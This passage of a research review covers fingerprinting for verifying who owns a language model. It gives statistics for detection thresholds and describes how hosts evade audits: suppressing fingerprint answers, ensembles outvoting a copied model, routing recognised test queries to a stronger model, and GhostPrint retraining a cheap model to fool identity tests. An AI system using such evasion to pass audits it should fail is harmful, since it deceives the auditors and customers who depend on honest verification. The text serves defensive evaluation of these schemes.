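$$P(X\ge m)=\sum_{j=m}^{M}\binom{M}{j}p^j(1-p)^{M-j}$$

Suppose a verifier sends 128 queries and the host suppresses 95% of the fingerprint answers (an ASR of 95%), leaving six matches. If an unrelated model matches one query in 1,000 by chance, the probability that it produces six or more matches is about 5 in a billion, so the verifier would still detect the fingerprint.

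Larger tests are even harder to evade. With 1,024 queries and the same chance rate, an ASR of 99% still leaves about ten matches, which an unrelated model would reach in about one of every seven million tests.

All of this depends on the chance rate, which a lenient matching rule raises. Here is the same result, six matches in 128 queries, under three chance rates.

| Chance that an unrelated model matches a query | Chance of six or more matches |
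|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 20 | 6 in 10 |

Dependence between queries is just as harmful. Suppose the 128 queries are really 16 questions in eight wordings each, and an unrelated model that gives the secret answer to one wording gives it to all eight. A single coincidence then produces eight matches, so the chance of reaching six rises from 5 in a billion to about 1.6%. Rewording a question is still a good way to get past suppression, but the verifier should count matches on several wordings of the same question as one match.

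If the host suppresses every fingerprint answer, the verifier has no matches to count. Several decoding and ensemble attacks reached an ASR of 100%, but often on only 10 or 16 fingerprints. These sets are too small to distinguish an ASR of 100% from one of 95%, at which fewer than one fingerprint would match on average. A verifier with 1,024 fingerprints might still find enough matches, so these attacks need testing on larger sets.

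### Catching copies without accusing the innocent

The verifier must also decide in advance how many matches count as proof. In the illustration, six is only the typical number, and the verifier will sometimes get fewer by chance. The options below assume that each fingerprint answer independently has a 5% chance of getting past the host.

| Matches required out of 128 | Copies caught | Unrelated models accused |
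|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 4 | 89% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 77% | 1 in 4 million |
| 6 | 62% | 1 in 200 million |

The right threshold depends on how many models the verifier tests. For a single suspect, four matches might be enough. An owner who scanned 100,000 services and required only three matches would, on average, accuse about 30 innocent hosts.

The chance rate itself is hard to know. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues avoid measuring it by using a worst case. The secret answer is one of *k* words chosen at random, so no unrelated model can match it with a probability above 1/*k*, however similar the two models are. The false-accusation rate is then at most

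$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With *k* = 3, a verifier who wants this rate below 1 in 1,000 needs 64 matches out of 128, and a host could easily keep the count below that. The bound is very cautious, however. If an unrelated model matched at a rate of 1.4%, the average probability of the secret answers before training, six matches would happen by chance about once in 100 tests. That is far lower than the worst-case rate, but still too high for a serious accusation.

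Choosing from more words would lower the bound, and the model's benchmark scores stayed flat up to *k* = 10. The alternative is to measure the chance rate on many unrelated models, including close competitors trained on similar data, and use the highest rate found.

With SimPrint, someone could falsely claim a rival's model by questioning it first and then labelling its answers so that they spell any name. Chain&Hash uses its hashes to guard against this kind of claim. *From Bits to Beliefs* therefore requires owners to lodge a hash of the name and seed with a timestamping service before releasing the model. This requires less trust than iSeal, which gives the authority control of both the key and the texts, whereas the timestamping service never learns the secrets.

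### Secret queries from a predictable source

A host may know what kind of queries to expect even when the verifier keeps the exact queries secret. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied how much a host can do with that knowledge. Their host advertises a strong model, serves a cheaper one and wants the test to report a match, which is the opposite of what a host hiding a stolen model wants.

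The simplest attack tested leaves the weights alone. A small network learns to recognise test queries and sends them to the strong model, while customers get the weak one. Against LLMmap, which uses a few distinctive queries, this raised the share of tests passed from 4–12% to 35–70%. It made no difference against a classifier that used everyday conversation as its queries, presumably because the network had nothing distinctive to recognise.

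Their own method, GhostPrint, retrains the weak model, so it goes beyond manipulating queries and answers. The host collects the kind of queries it expects and trains the weak model on the strong model's answers to them. The host also builds its own version of the verifier's test. The weak model then writes several answers to each query, and the host trains it further on the answers that this test rates as most like the strong model's.

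A small model can't imitate a large one on every input, but Zhang, Li and Wang argue that it doesn't need to. Let *R* be the difference between corresponding layers of the two models, and let *r* be the number of independent directions in which the retraining can adjust the weak layer. The smallest achievable average squared error on the test queries is at most

$$\|R\|^2\sum_{i>r}\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how much the queries vary in their *i*-th most important direction. If they vary in no more than *r* directions, the sum is zero and the layer can be imitated perfectly on those queries. The result concerns a single layer, so it explains why narrow tests are weak but doesn't predict how a whole model will do.

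The figures below are the shares of tests that accepted the weak model as the strong one, before and after GhostPrint. The genuine strong model's score is in brackets.

| Weak model and its claimed identity | LLMmap | Classifier on everyday conversation | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B as 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) |
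| Phi-3-mini as medium | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

The weak models kept nearly all their original accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. LLMmap was the easiest test to fool, and Model Equality Testing, which used varied queries, was the hardest. However, Model Equality Testing had accepted two of the weak models fairly often before any retraining.

Private queries did better in the TrFP test by Tang and colleagues, where the host could only guess which texts the owner would use. The two experiments use different fingerprints and have opposite aims, but they suggest that keeping queries secret helps more when the host can't sample from the same source as the owner.

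Zhang, Li and Wang argue that a credible audit must publish its method and queries, because relying on a secret procedure is poor security. A middle way, borrowed from cryptography, is to publish the method and keep a key secret. A trusted judge could hold the queries, as in iSeal, and release each batch only after using it.

### Four recommendations, and how newer schemes measure up

After defeating most of the ten schemes they attacked, Nasery, Contente and colleagues made four recommendations. Fingerprint queries should be indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The answers should not stand out in the model's probabilities. Verification should not depend on the model reproducing a memorised text. Finally, fingerprints should be independent of one another, and a host should not be able to discover them by prompting the model.

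The ratings below are judgements from the published designs and tests, and "untested" means that no experiment described so far settles the point.

| Scheme | Natural queries | Inconspicuous answers | No recital | Independent and hard to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSeal | No | Untested | Partly | Partly, as one key covers every pair |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Yes | No | No | Partly, as repeated answer words stand out |
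| Mixed-language triggers | Partly | Untested | No | Untested |
| SimPrint | Yes | Untested | Mostly | Untested |
| Domain watermark | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, as all answers share the same green lists |
| Stemma | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly, as its questions are public |

Newer fingerprints are not reliably better. The mixed-language fingerprints that Cui and colleagues presented in July 2026 follow the first recommendation with some care, but each trigger still has one fixed answer, which must come at the start of the response. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, from August, avoids both problems. It leaves the model unchanged, so the host has no planted answer to find, and it reduces each response to a label before comparing.

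Some of the recommendations conflict. Natural questions with sensible answers get past filters, but unrelated models are more likely to give those answers by chance, so the verifier needs more matches. The second recommendation could also reduce durability, since less confident answers may be easier to displace.

The list also has a gap, because Nasery, Contente and colleagues assumed that the host has no other model of equal quality. SimPrint comes close to meeting their recommendations, but an ensemble could probably defeat it. On the 96 edited questions, two unrelated helper models would often prefer the answer that the original model gave before editing, and they could outvote the copied model. If they outvoted it every time, only the 96 unedited questions would still match, which is the score expected from a model unrelated to the owner's.
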